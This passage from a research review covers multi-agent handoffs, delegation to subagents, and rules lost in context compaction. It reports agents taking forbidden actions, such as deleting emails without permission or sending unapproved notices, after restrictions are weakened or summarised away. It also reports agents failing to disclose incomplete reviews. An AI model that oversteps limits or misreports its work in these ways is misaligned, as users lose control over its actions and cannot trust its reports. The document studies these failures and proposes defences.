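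In ToolObserver, an agent attempts real tasks with the tools, then a second model reads the records and revises the tool documentation, and the cycle repeats. For chess and search, the second model receives the outcomes of the training tasks and keeps only the lessons that recur across several batches. For the ordinary functions, it receives only the results and error messages.

The table gives results for GPT-5. The function score is the share of tasks completed correctly, the chess score is how often the agent chose the best engine, and the search score is the share of correct answers.

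| Task | Starting documentation | After ToolObserver | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions without parameter details | 0% | 86% | 95% |
| Chess engines for different stages of a game | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess engines of different strengths | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Nine specialised search tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same tools plus a general search | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

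When the functions had neither descriptions nor parameter names, ToolObserver achieved an absolute score of 80%, compared with 44% for Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately. In chess, Play2Prompt produced a vague description of the strongest engine and a clear one of the second strongest, and the agent kept choosing the second strongest.

The function results suggest that agents can learn about an undocumented parameter quickly, because a wrong call soon produces an error. The quality of a chess engine is harder to judge from the result of a game, which depends on many moves. An undocumented restriction may be harder still to discover. A notice to a legacy customer would go out without an error, so the subagent could use the tool for months and never learn that it needed approval to send one.

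### Tools that interfere with one another

An agent can still confuse a clearly described tool with another one. Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common name was "search", which 32 servers used. MCP had no formal way to distinguish them. OpenAI's software for building agents reports an error when two tools share a name, while Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each name. Prefixes don't help an agent choose between tools such as "web_search", "websearch" and "google_search", whose names differ but suggest the same job.

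The 775 tools are about 6% of the 12,643 that Microsoft's survey catalogued, whereas Wang and colleagues reported repeated names in 73% of their cases. Microsoft removed servers with identical features, while Wang and colleagues also counted names that overlapped in meaning. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how often two tools will have exactly the same name.

Tools can also rest on conflicting assumptions. Microsoft describes what could happen if its multi-agent system Magentic-One gained a server for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The orchestrator could then reach GitHub through a browser, the command line or the new server. Switching to another branch (a separate version of the code) in the browser does not switch it on the command line, and permission to use the server does not log the browser in. Even if each tool's description were correct, the agents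 could lose track of which version they were changing.

An agent may also bypass the tool its designer intended. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of MCP and command-line tools, only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. A restriction in one tool's description may therefore have little effect if the agent can do the same thing another way. For example, a warning in a mailing tool's description about legacy accounts would not apply to a subagent that sent email from the command line.

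Tool results can also mislead an agent. MCP lets a server mark a result as an error, but many servers return errors as ordinary text. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error mark contained errors. One search tool returned only "error: job", which does little to help an agent decide what to do next.

### Writing for an unknown reader

An MCP server sends the same tool descriptions to every client, whichever model will read them. Its author should still state a date format or a condition for calling the tool, because the model often has no other source for this information before it acts. But the tests of individual fields suggest that no single description suits every model. Even labeling a parameter as optional, which only states a fact about the tool, appeared to make one model perform worse.

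The agent's developer knows which model will read a tool's description, so it makes sense for the developer to do some of the adapting. Hasan and colleagues built software that replaces a server's descriptions with the developer's own versions without changing the server. They also propose that MCP separate purpose, guidance, limits and examples into different fields, so that a client can load only what its model needs. Microsoft suggests that marketplaces could offer versions for particular models and that authors should list the models they have tested. But a locally edited description can become outdated, because a server may change its tools at any time.

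Even a well-tested tool description is a weak way to enforce a binding restriction. For example, if no notice may go to a legacy customer without approval, the mailing service should enforce that rule in its code, whichever tool or command the agent uses to reach it. The description should still state the rule so that the agent can seek approval before it tries to send.

An orchestrator usually has more information about its reader than a tool's author does. It can often find out which model and tools a subagent has, and it writes for one task at a time. This lets it tailor a brief in ways a tool's author can't, provided it identifies what the subagent is missing.

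## Experiments in which one agent briefs another

An orchestrator can tailor a brief to its subagent, but it can also write its own mistakes into the brief. Stojanovska and colleagues tested the overall effect of delegation by giving the same questions to a single agent and to an orchestrator with subagents, using the same models and search tools. Delegation lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

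### The same questions with and without subagents

Each prompt asked for one kind of fact about several items: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, the growth rates of four economies or the launch years of four products. Each question set had two versions, one covering facts from 2014 to 2021, before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the other covering facts from 2025 and 2026 that became available after the cutoffs.

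Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B each ran in four configurations. With no tools, the model answered from memory. As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator had to split the prompt and send every part to a subagent. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer a part from memory if it judged that no search was needed. In both delegation configurations, the orchestrator could not search and saw only each subagent's final answer.

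| Configuration | Correct, older facts | Correct, facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

When orchestrators had to delegate, they matched the single agent on older facts but scored nine points lower on facts from after the cutoff. Across the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, they did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. When delegation was optional, they did worse in 22 and better in 7, and they answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly.

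The search limits may explain part of the gap. For five books, a single agent could make ten searches in total, while an orchestrator could call subagents ten times, with two searches per call, for up to twenty searches. But a single agent could spend six of its searches on one obscure book, whereas a subagent had to stop after two, and the next one started without knowing what the first had tried.

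### Wrong assumptions in the brief

Orchestrators told to make each brief self-contained often added details that the user had not given, such as the author or whether a title was a novel or a film. GPT-5 added the type of work to as many as 98% of its briefs about older books. When delegation was forced, 93% of those additions were correct for older books, but only 6% for books from 2026.

One prompt mentioned *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, but this was the wrong answer to the user's question. Every expression in the brief had a clear meaning, so the subagent had no information gap to notice.

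A subagent may keep a false assumption even when it finds evidence against it. The orchestrator mistook the novel *The Calamity Club* for a film, and although the subagent's search results mentioned the book three times, it still guessed 1913. The orchestrator gave that year as its final answer.

Single agents also made false assumptions in their searches. For the 2026 books, 37% of the types of work that GPT-5 added to its first searches were wrong. But a single agent still had the user's request in its context when the results came back, so it was more likely to spot the mistake.

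The prompts may have encouraged these errors. They seem to have asked for each title's release year without saying that the titles were books, and "release" suggests a film or a song. A brief in the user's own words would have avoided the false detail but left the subagent with the same ambiguity.

Banning additions could also remove useful ones. In one run, naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* helped the subagent find the right book. An orchestrator could instead mark which details came from the user and which it had inferred, but the study did not test this.

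### Failures the orchestrator could not see

Websites often blocked the agents from opening a page. Single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it.

The 19-point gap between single agents and forced delegation is much wider than the gap across all the questions, which fits this explanation. But the configurations did not encounter blocked pages on the same questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

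Stojanovska and colleagues then told subagents to report any page they could not open, and repeated the questions about growth rates in 2025. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored as a single agent, while the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. Each test had only 30 prompts, so either change could be due to chance.

A subagent may need to report more than a list of failures. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents send the orchestrator the state of their work, a request for any change they need, and evidence from their tools. Success fell when the researchers removed any one of these, and it fell most without the evidence, because the orchestrator had no tool results to help it judge whether the report was reliable. A subagent that can't open a page could therefore include the error message and the address,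 so the orchestrator can decide whether to try elsewhere.

Newer models still leave failures out of their reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files. They required subagents in half of the 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the rest. Requiring subagents made agents more likely to read at least one line of every file. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

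These figures describe the final report to the user, so they can't show whether a subagent hid the gap or the orchestrator left it out. Smyth and colleagues used records of the agents' tool calls to determine which files they had read, without relying on a model's judgement. An orchestrator's software could make the same check before accepting a subagent's claim that it has finished.

### Asking again for a correct answer

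Orchestrators sent a subagent's question out again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about newer ones. The rates for all answers, right or wrong, were almost the same, at 6.6% and 8.6%. An answer's correctness therefore seems to have had little effect on whether the orchestrator asked again.

Orchestrators openly questioned or rejected about 3% of all answers but no more than 0.3% of correct ones, so the case of *A Gathering of Shadows*, in which an orchestrator dismissed the right year, was unusual. Orchestrators more often wasted effort by asking again. On one set of questions, GPT-5 asked again for 54% of the tasks it delegated.

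A fresh subagent given the same brief will inherit the same false assumption, which limits its value as a second opinion. Asking the first subagent for its source might settle the doubt with less work, but the orchestrator in this experiment could not do that because every call started a subagent with an empty context.

### Where delegation helped

Qwen3-30B, generally the weakest of the four as a single agent, scored higher under forced delegation in six of its eight tests, by up to 25 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 73% to 89% on the older products. GPT-5, the strongest single agent, had the largest drop.

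All four models date from 2025, but a newer study of agents that analyse data found a similar pattern. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), adding an orchestrator raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 cases where a single agent had scored 45% or less, by 14 points on average across the 18. It lowered accuracy in 13 of the 17 cases where the single agent had scored higher. Part of this difference is probably because low scores leave more room to improve. Orchestration also helped more where the single agent had tended to answer without using any tools, so some of its benefit may come from getting agents to use them.

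Ding and colleagues compared single agents with orchestrators on 166 office tasks, using eight models from 2026. Most of the open models solved more tasks when they could delegate. Qwen 3.8 Max gained 10.2 percentage points at about a dollar more per task, and Kimi K3 gained the same amount at 40 cents less. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer tasks and cost more. All eight models ran in software from Kimi's developer, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage.

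In 305 of the 625 cases where the version with subagents did better, the main agent solved the task without delegating. The average gains are therefore weaker evidence about handoffs than they appear to be. In more than half the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause was a subagent's failure that carried through to the final result.

Ding and colleagues also gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an expert plan of when to delegate, what to delegate and to which kind of subagent. With the plan, the model solved about as many of the delegated tasks as it did alone, in somewhat fewer steps, but at more than three times the cost. The model still had to write the briefs itself, so it could divide the work correctly and still explain it badly.

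### A restriction can be mentioned without having force

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* studies handoffs in which the next agent could do something forbidden. In one example, a company wants to send out a summary about a vendor before a deadline, but a reviewer finds that a security team has not yet given the required approval. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

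The restriction is still mentioned, but it is no longer binding. A reader who checked only whether the handoff covered approval would find nothing missing. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss constraint drift, in which a rule remains in a prompt or summary but stops governing the action it was meant to govern.

The vendor study describes a binding restriction with four fields:

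1. Stop status: the agent must not take the action for now.
2. Prerequisite: what has to happen first.
3. Responsible authority: who can make it happen.
4. Fallback: what the agent may do in the meantime.

For the legacy accounts in batch B, a brief could read: "Do not send notices to legacy accounts. Each one needs approval that only the user can give, and we do not have it. Until we do, save those notices as drafts."

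The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations, and the reviewer identified the restriction correctly in every run. When the handoff included the restriction unchanged, it was not weakened and the next agent never took the forbidden action. Restrictions weakened when the writer summarised them, fitted them into an existing plan, or left someone else to sort out the approval. Repeated summarising weakened the most, at 97.2%. A summary that kept the structure of the original record weakened 27.8%, and none of those runs ended in a forbidden action.

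### Restoring the four fields

To test a repair, the researchers ran 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, twice each. They then added the missing statements without changing the rest of the text and ran the handoffs again. The table shows how often the next agent recognised that it had to stop and how often it chose the forbidden action.

| What the researchers added to the handoff | Recognised the restriction | Chose the forbidden action |
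|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |

The stop status, which tells the agent to wait, mattered most. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, agents chose the forbidden action 81.2% of the time with no repair. Adding only the stop status reduced this to zero, while adding only the prerequisite, which tells the agent what is missing, reduced it to 73.4%.

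Once the agent had been told to stop, the other three fields made little difference to whether it did. They probably matter more afterwards, because an agent that knows only that it must not send a notice can't tell whom to ask or what to do with the notice in the meantime. The experiment ended when the agent chose an action, so it could not measure this.

Besides the wording, the repair changed the status labels in the handoff and, when it added the fallback, replaced the recommended action with the safe one. That replacement can't explain the whole effect, because agents also avoided the forbidden action when the researchers left the fallback out. Still, someone repairing a brief should change its final instruction too, because a line such as "send the notices" would conflict with a rule against contacting legacy accounts.

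The 85.2% rate does not estimate how often agents break rules at work, because the tasks were invented, the agents chose from a short list of actions, and their instructions told them that a caveat alone did not block anything. A more cautious agent might have stopped at the word "approval". Results also varied by model. Across the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini never chose a forbidden action, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 58.3% of runs.

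### Why a safe action can hide a damaged handoff

The researchers also ran the same 64 handoffs without repairing them, but told the next agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the restriction was still weakened in 95.3% of the handoffs. A stricter version of the instruction reduced forbidden actions to zero.

The safe result came from the reader's caution, which a later reader may not share. A developer who looked only at what the agents did could miss this, because the system would seem to work. Suppose a subagent receives only a weak warning that some legacy accounts may need approval. It checks for that approval, holds the notices back, and copies the warning into its own handoff. A second subagent, with no instruction to check, then sends the notices.

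A team that waits for a forbidden action can also miss earlier, less severe damage. In one comparison of summaries, a light summary weakened a quarter of the restrictions but caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them, and more than half of the runs that used it ended in a forbidden action.

Developers therefore need to test the handoff's text as well as the outcome. They can ask a separate model whether the text still makes the action depend on the approval. When five models judged 240 handoffs on this question without knowing how the agents had behaved, their majority verdict matched the study's own scoring in 93% of cases. Agreement was only 65% on whether a handoff still named the person responsible, so that field needs a more careful check.

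### Restrictions lost in compaction

An agent can also lose a restriction when it hands off to itself through compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions.

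The summary omitted the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the restriction (8%). When the user repeated the restriction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam, which would have conflicted with the repeated restriction.

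Wang and colleagues then inserted restrictions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. On average, only 17% survived compaction, though GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the material. The researchers had built many of the long conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, so a summariser could reasonably have treated an early instruction as out of date. But the results were little better for 126 real restrictions from software projects, of which no method kept more than 28.6%.

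Restrictions survived a little more often when the user marked them as important, said they applied to the whole session, or repeated them. With one summariser, the first two changes together raised survival from 9% to 24%. Shorter conversations helped more. In one set of sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of restrictions when summarising only 10,000 tokens.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models followed rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but they broke one in 30% of runs after the context was compacted into a summary. The summaries were deliberately very short. When Chen allowed 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

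Compaction raised violations of rules specific to the organisation by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A model may refuse to disclose the number because of its training, but it has not learned from training that legacy accounts need approval. A developer who tested compaction only with obviously dangerous requests could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

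The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that read it. In one comparison, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that giving the work to a more careful agent won't make up for a summary that omits the rule.

### Keeping the restriction word for word

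Both studies fixed the problem by keeping restrictions out of the summary. Chen's method, pinning, stores each rule in its original words and adds it back after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to zero, and the pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full conversation, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

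Wang and colleagues automated the first step. A small model reads each message from the user, copies any restriction it finds into a list, and attaches the list to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the restrictions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of responses that respected the restriction rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

The small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a restriction that the agent found in a file or a tool result. A developer can put rules known in advance in the system prompt. In Chen's tests, compaction didn't damage rules placed there, because the software didn't change that part of the context. But an orchestrator often learns of a restriction halfway through a job, as the lead agent did with the legacy accounts.

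The same loss appeared when some of Chen's artificial tasks ran in widely used agent software. DeepSeek V4 Flash's violation rate rose from zero to 65% with LangGraph's summariser, and the model broke the rule every time with an AutoGen component that keeps only the most recent messages. Neither study followed real users through weeks of work, so these rates do not measure how often compaction causes harm in practice.

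Pinning works only for a rule that someone has stated clearly enough to quote. If the user corrected three drafts in the same way but never explained why, there is no sentence to pin. The agent also needs to know when a restriction no longer applies, such as after the user approves the notices. Chen found that models can't reliably tell a real change of policy from text that imitates one, so approval should reach the agent through a channel that can't carry text from other agents or documents.

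## Experiments in which an agent continues another's unfinished work

Pinning preserves a rule that someone has already stated. An agent that takes over half-finished work also needs to know things nobody has worked out yet, such as why the last three attempts failed. A continuation note can contain only what its writer noticed and thought worth recording. Three studies from 2026 measured the effect of this limit, one in artificial worlds with known rules and two in real software projects. They seem at first to disagree about whether changing the agent does harm.

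### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with one

Liu's worlds, built to rule out a lack of skill, work like small puzzle games. The agent reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions, and reads the resulting screen. Nobody tells it the goal. A row of five marks shows its progress, so each attempt, or "life", scores from 0 to 5. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a hidden rule that stops play.

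One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move first. The agent must complete the operation four times, and the life ends if it hasn't done so within three moves of any start. The agent sees only lamps changing and lives ending. The starting values and the winning moves change from life to life, so only the rules are worth passing on.

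In one condition, a single agent played eight lives in one conversation and kept its whole history. In the other condition, a chain of eight agents played one life each. Every agent after the first received only a new note of up to 300 characters written by its predecessor. Both conditions used the same situations in the same order. The table gives average scores for the fifth to eighth lives, along with the scores of agents that received nothing and agents that received the designer's statement of the rules.

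| Model | No information | Chain with notes | One agent with its history | Designer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

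All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history never reached the later agents. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, it matched the third life, and for gpt-5.6-luna, it fell between the second and third. The chains were still improving at the end, so their learning was slow but had not stalled.

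### Where the loss comes from

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the record of the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each note's writer has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu ran two more chains to separate the effects of these differences. The scores below are for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| Condition | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
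|---|---|---|---|
| R | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| C | A 300-character note | The raw record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| F | The raw record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| M | Its own history (one agent throughout) | No note | 4.24 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits exactly:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

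4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

The −0.05 is the effect of changing the agent. A fresh copy of the model that read the complete record did as well as the original agent. A single compression of that record into a note lost 0.82 marks. Repeated compression, with each note based on the previous one, lost the remaining 1.82 marks, 70% of the total.

Repeated compression accounted for 82% of gpt-6-astra's loss on its own ten worst worlds. It accounted for only 40% with the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which lost about as much in a single compression and summarised less well even when it had all the material available.

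Liu picked these worlds because the loss was largest there. This probably exaggerates the loss, since a chain that was merely unlucky would also qualify. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks gpt-6.1-sol lost, or 61%. On 29 worlds, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks gpt-6-astra lost.

An example with customer records shows how the same 300 characters can contain more information. Suppose three agents clean batch B in turn, and each finds one customer whose newest entry lacks a phone number that an older entry had. Each takes this for a single odd record, so none mentions it. An agent that read all three logs would see that the "keep the newest entry" rule is deleting phone numbers, while an agent that read only the latest note would have nothing to compare its own odd record with.

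Liu's grading of the notes fits this account. In gpt-6.1-sol's ordinary chains, 89% of the facts that one note stated correctly were still correct in the next note, but only 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. In a sample of 12 worlds that included the ten worst, late notes stated 24% of the facts correctly when their writers had only the previous note, and 47% when the writers had the record.

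### Why better instructions recovered little

An obvious remedy is to ask for a better note. Liu tried three such requests with gpt-6.1-sol on the same ten worlds, where the plain request had led to a score of 1.65:

- Asking the writer to revise the inherited note instead of starting again raised the score to 1.98.
- Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. With 600 characters the ledger gave 1.95, while a plain note of that length gave 2.48.
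- Asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain gave 3.49 at 1,500 characters, compared with 3.83 for a plain note of that length.

None of these requests gives the writer any new information. A ledger has a place for open questions, but the writer can list only those that occurred to it during one life or that the previous writer passed on, because the observations that would have raised others are gone.

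A plain note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, more than twice the score at 300, but extending it to 3,000 brought no further gain. The rules themselves fit into 300 characters, as the designer's notes show. Liu suggests that a longer note helps because it can include raw observations as well as conclusions, so it partly replaces the record. Writers who could read the record gained nothing from the extra room.

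### Stronger models lose on harder worlds

A note can easily pass on what the next agent needs when one life is enough to work out a world. Liu grouped the worlds by how many lives gpt-6.1-sol, playing alone with its history, took to first reach the goal. In the chain, scores fell by 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it had solved within two lives, by 0.62 on the 20 that took three or four, and by 1.01 on the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

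A model that can't learn a world even with its full history has little to hand over. In the "machine" worlds, players must compare several settings to work out what an indicator means. gpt-6.1-sol lost 2.23 marks in these worlds and gpt-6-astra lost 1.20. The four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 because they had learned so little. The weaker models' largest losses came in worlds that the two strongest models found easy.

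The loss therefore occurs on tasks that a model can only just learn, and with a better model it occurs on harder tasks. A team that upgrades its agents may find that its old handoffs work well, then have the same trouble again when it gives the agents more ambitious jobs.

### What iterated learning predicts

Liu connects these results to iterated learning, the study of what happens when each learner is taught by the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the mathematics for languages. In their model, each learner sees some sentences from its predecessor, infers which language produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner.

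Their two-language case can be restated for notes. Suppose a hidden rule is either A or B, and each agent reads a note, forms a belief and writes the next note, without testing anything. After a note by someone who believed A, the reader comes away believing B 10% of the time. After a note by someone who believed B, the reader comes away believing A 30% of the time. In the long run the share of agents that believe A settles at

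0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

With every handoff, the gap between 75% and the share of chains that believe A shrinks to 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 of its previous size. After eight handoffs, less than 2% of the original gap is left, so the transmission errors lead about three-quarters of such chains to believe A, whether the first agent believed A or B.

Griffiths and Kalish proved a more general result for chains of learners who follow the rules of probability and pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to how likely it seems. These chains converge on the learners' prior, which is what they thought likely before seeing any data. If learners always pick the most likely hypothesis, the result also depends on how much information passes between them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of people had to learn the relation between two quantities. The chains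 settled on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relation they started from.

Liu's agents had an advantage, because each could also learn from its own experience. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) is a closer match. It models learners that each make a new observation and then pass on a compressed version of their beliefs. If nothing is lost in passing, the chain learns exactly as much as one learner who sees all the evidence. The paper simulated 20 generations with different limits on how much each message could carry. With a tight limit, later learners did worse than the first. With a moderate limit, performance dipped, recovered and then levelled off. With a generous limit, the chain did almost as well as if nothing were lost.

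This helps explain why 300 characters can be enough for a rule but too few for a chain. Passing on everything one believes means listing every explanation that is still possible and how likely each one is, which can take far more space than the answer. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) reports that knowledge built up over generations only when learners could tell each other how plausible different hypotheses were, and that watching what others did was not enough.

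The theory doesn't explain everything in Liu's results. It suggests that asking the writer how sure it is should help, but the ledger, a rough version of that, didn't. Liu also didn't show that the notes drifted towards what the models expected beforehand. Wrong statements made up only 6% of the facts in gpt-6.1-sol's late notes and 4% in gpt-6-astra's, so most of the lost information was left out rather than misstated.

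### Summaries of summaries in longer jobs

Many coding agents use a chain like Liu's every time they compact their context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that each summary is the agent's only account of the earlier work and also the source for the next summary, so the agent later treats anything in it as established, even if it never happened. In Liu's chains, gpt-6.1-sol repeated a wrong fact in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16%. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

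Yet Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found little harm on long, realistic tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They varied how full the context could get before compaction. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with two or fewer at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing papers at the lowest setting, where it scored 0.38, than at higher ones, where it scored about 0.60.

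Salle and colleagues think the tasks were forgiving because the goal was fixed and the agent's progress stayed on disk in files it could reread. Liu's agents had no files, so their knowledge existed only in the note. In the longer tasks, information that existed only in the context could still be lost. About one of three rules against cheating was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing by the tenth.

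Salle and colleagues also tried saving the whole history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This did no better than an ordinary summary. The result seems to contradict Liu's advice to keep the raw record, but Liu gave the record directly to the writer, whereas these agents had to decide to open the file. An agent that doesn't know what its summary left out has little reason to look. There may also have been little to recover in these tasks. The study covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs of each configuration, so it could have missed modest effects.

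### Taking over an interrupted coding task

Files on disk preserve the work but not the reasons for it. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much effort a successor spends reconstructing those reasons. The researchers used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. A Qwen model started each task. The researchers stopped it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if it got that far. This produced 181 interrupted states.

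At each handoff, a successor received the same half-edited code, either alone or with the full trace of the earlier agent's actions, a free-form summary, or structured notes. Software filled in some of the notes' fixed fields, such as the changed files and the last test command, and a model filled in others, such as the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next step. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, meaning logged actions and tool results.

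| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Code and full trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Code and free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

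Giving the successor any account of the earlier work cut events by 20% to 59% and the text it had to process by 42% to 63%. The code alone seems to have saved very little. The original Qwen runs had a median of 107 events, and a Qwen successor that inherited only the code took 99. The totals for the notes exclude the work of writing them, so the net saving is somewhat smaller.

The effect on solved tasks was less certain. The full trace helped all three successors, but the two kinds of notes made a statistically significant difference only for Devstral. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with the free-form summary than with the code alone, and 13 of those came from the 61 states, out of 181, in which the inherited code already passed the tests. Given only the code, Devstral apparently broke fixes that it didn't recognize as finished.

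Among the 110 states that still needed work, notes raised Devstral's success rate from 13.6% to 16.4% or 20.9%, depending on the format, and slightly lowered Gemma's. KC and Budathoki found that a short note sometimes left out an exact test command or a warning, and that some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation instead of checking the code. A full trace avoids the omissions, but with it the successor's first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with notes.

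### When a stronger or weaker model takes over

Users of coding agents often switch models partway through a job, either to a stronger model when a cheap one is making poor progress or to a cheaper one to save money once the hard part seems to be over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

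The receiving model always got the edited files, either alone, with the full trajectory (everything the earlier model had written, done and seen), or with a summary written by the outgoing or incoming model. The researchers tested switches at seven fixed points, from early in a typical run to halfway through. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
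|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full trajectory | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
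| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

The baselines differ between directions because the researchers compared only tasks that were still running at the switch.

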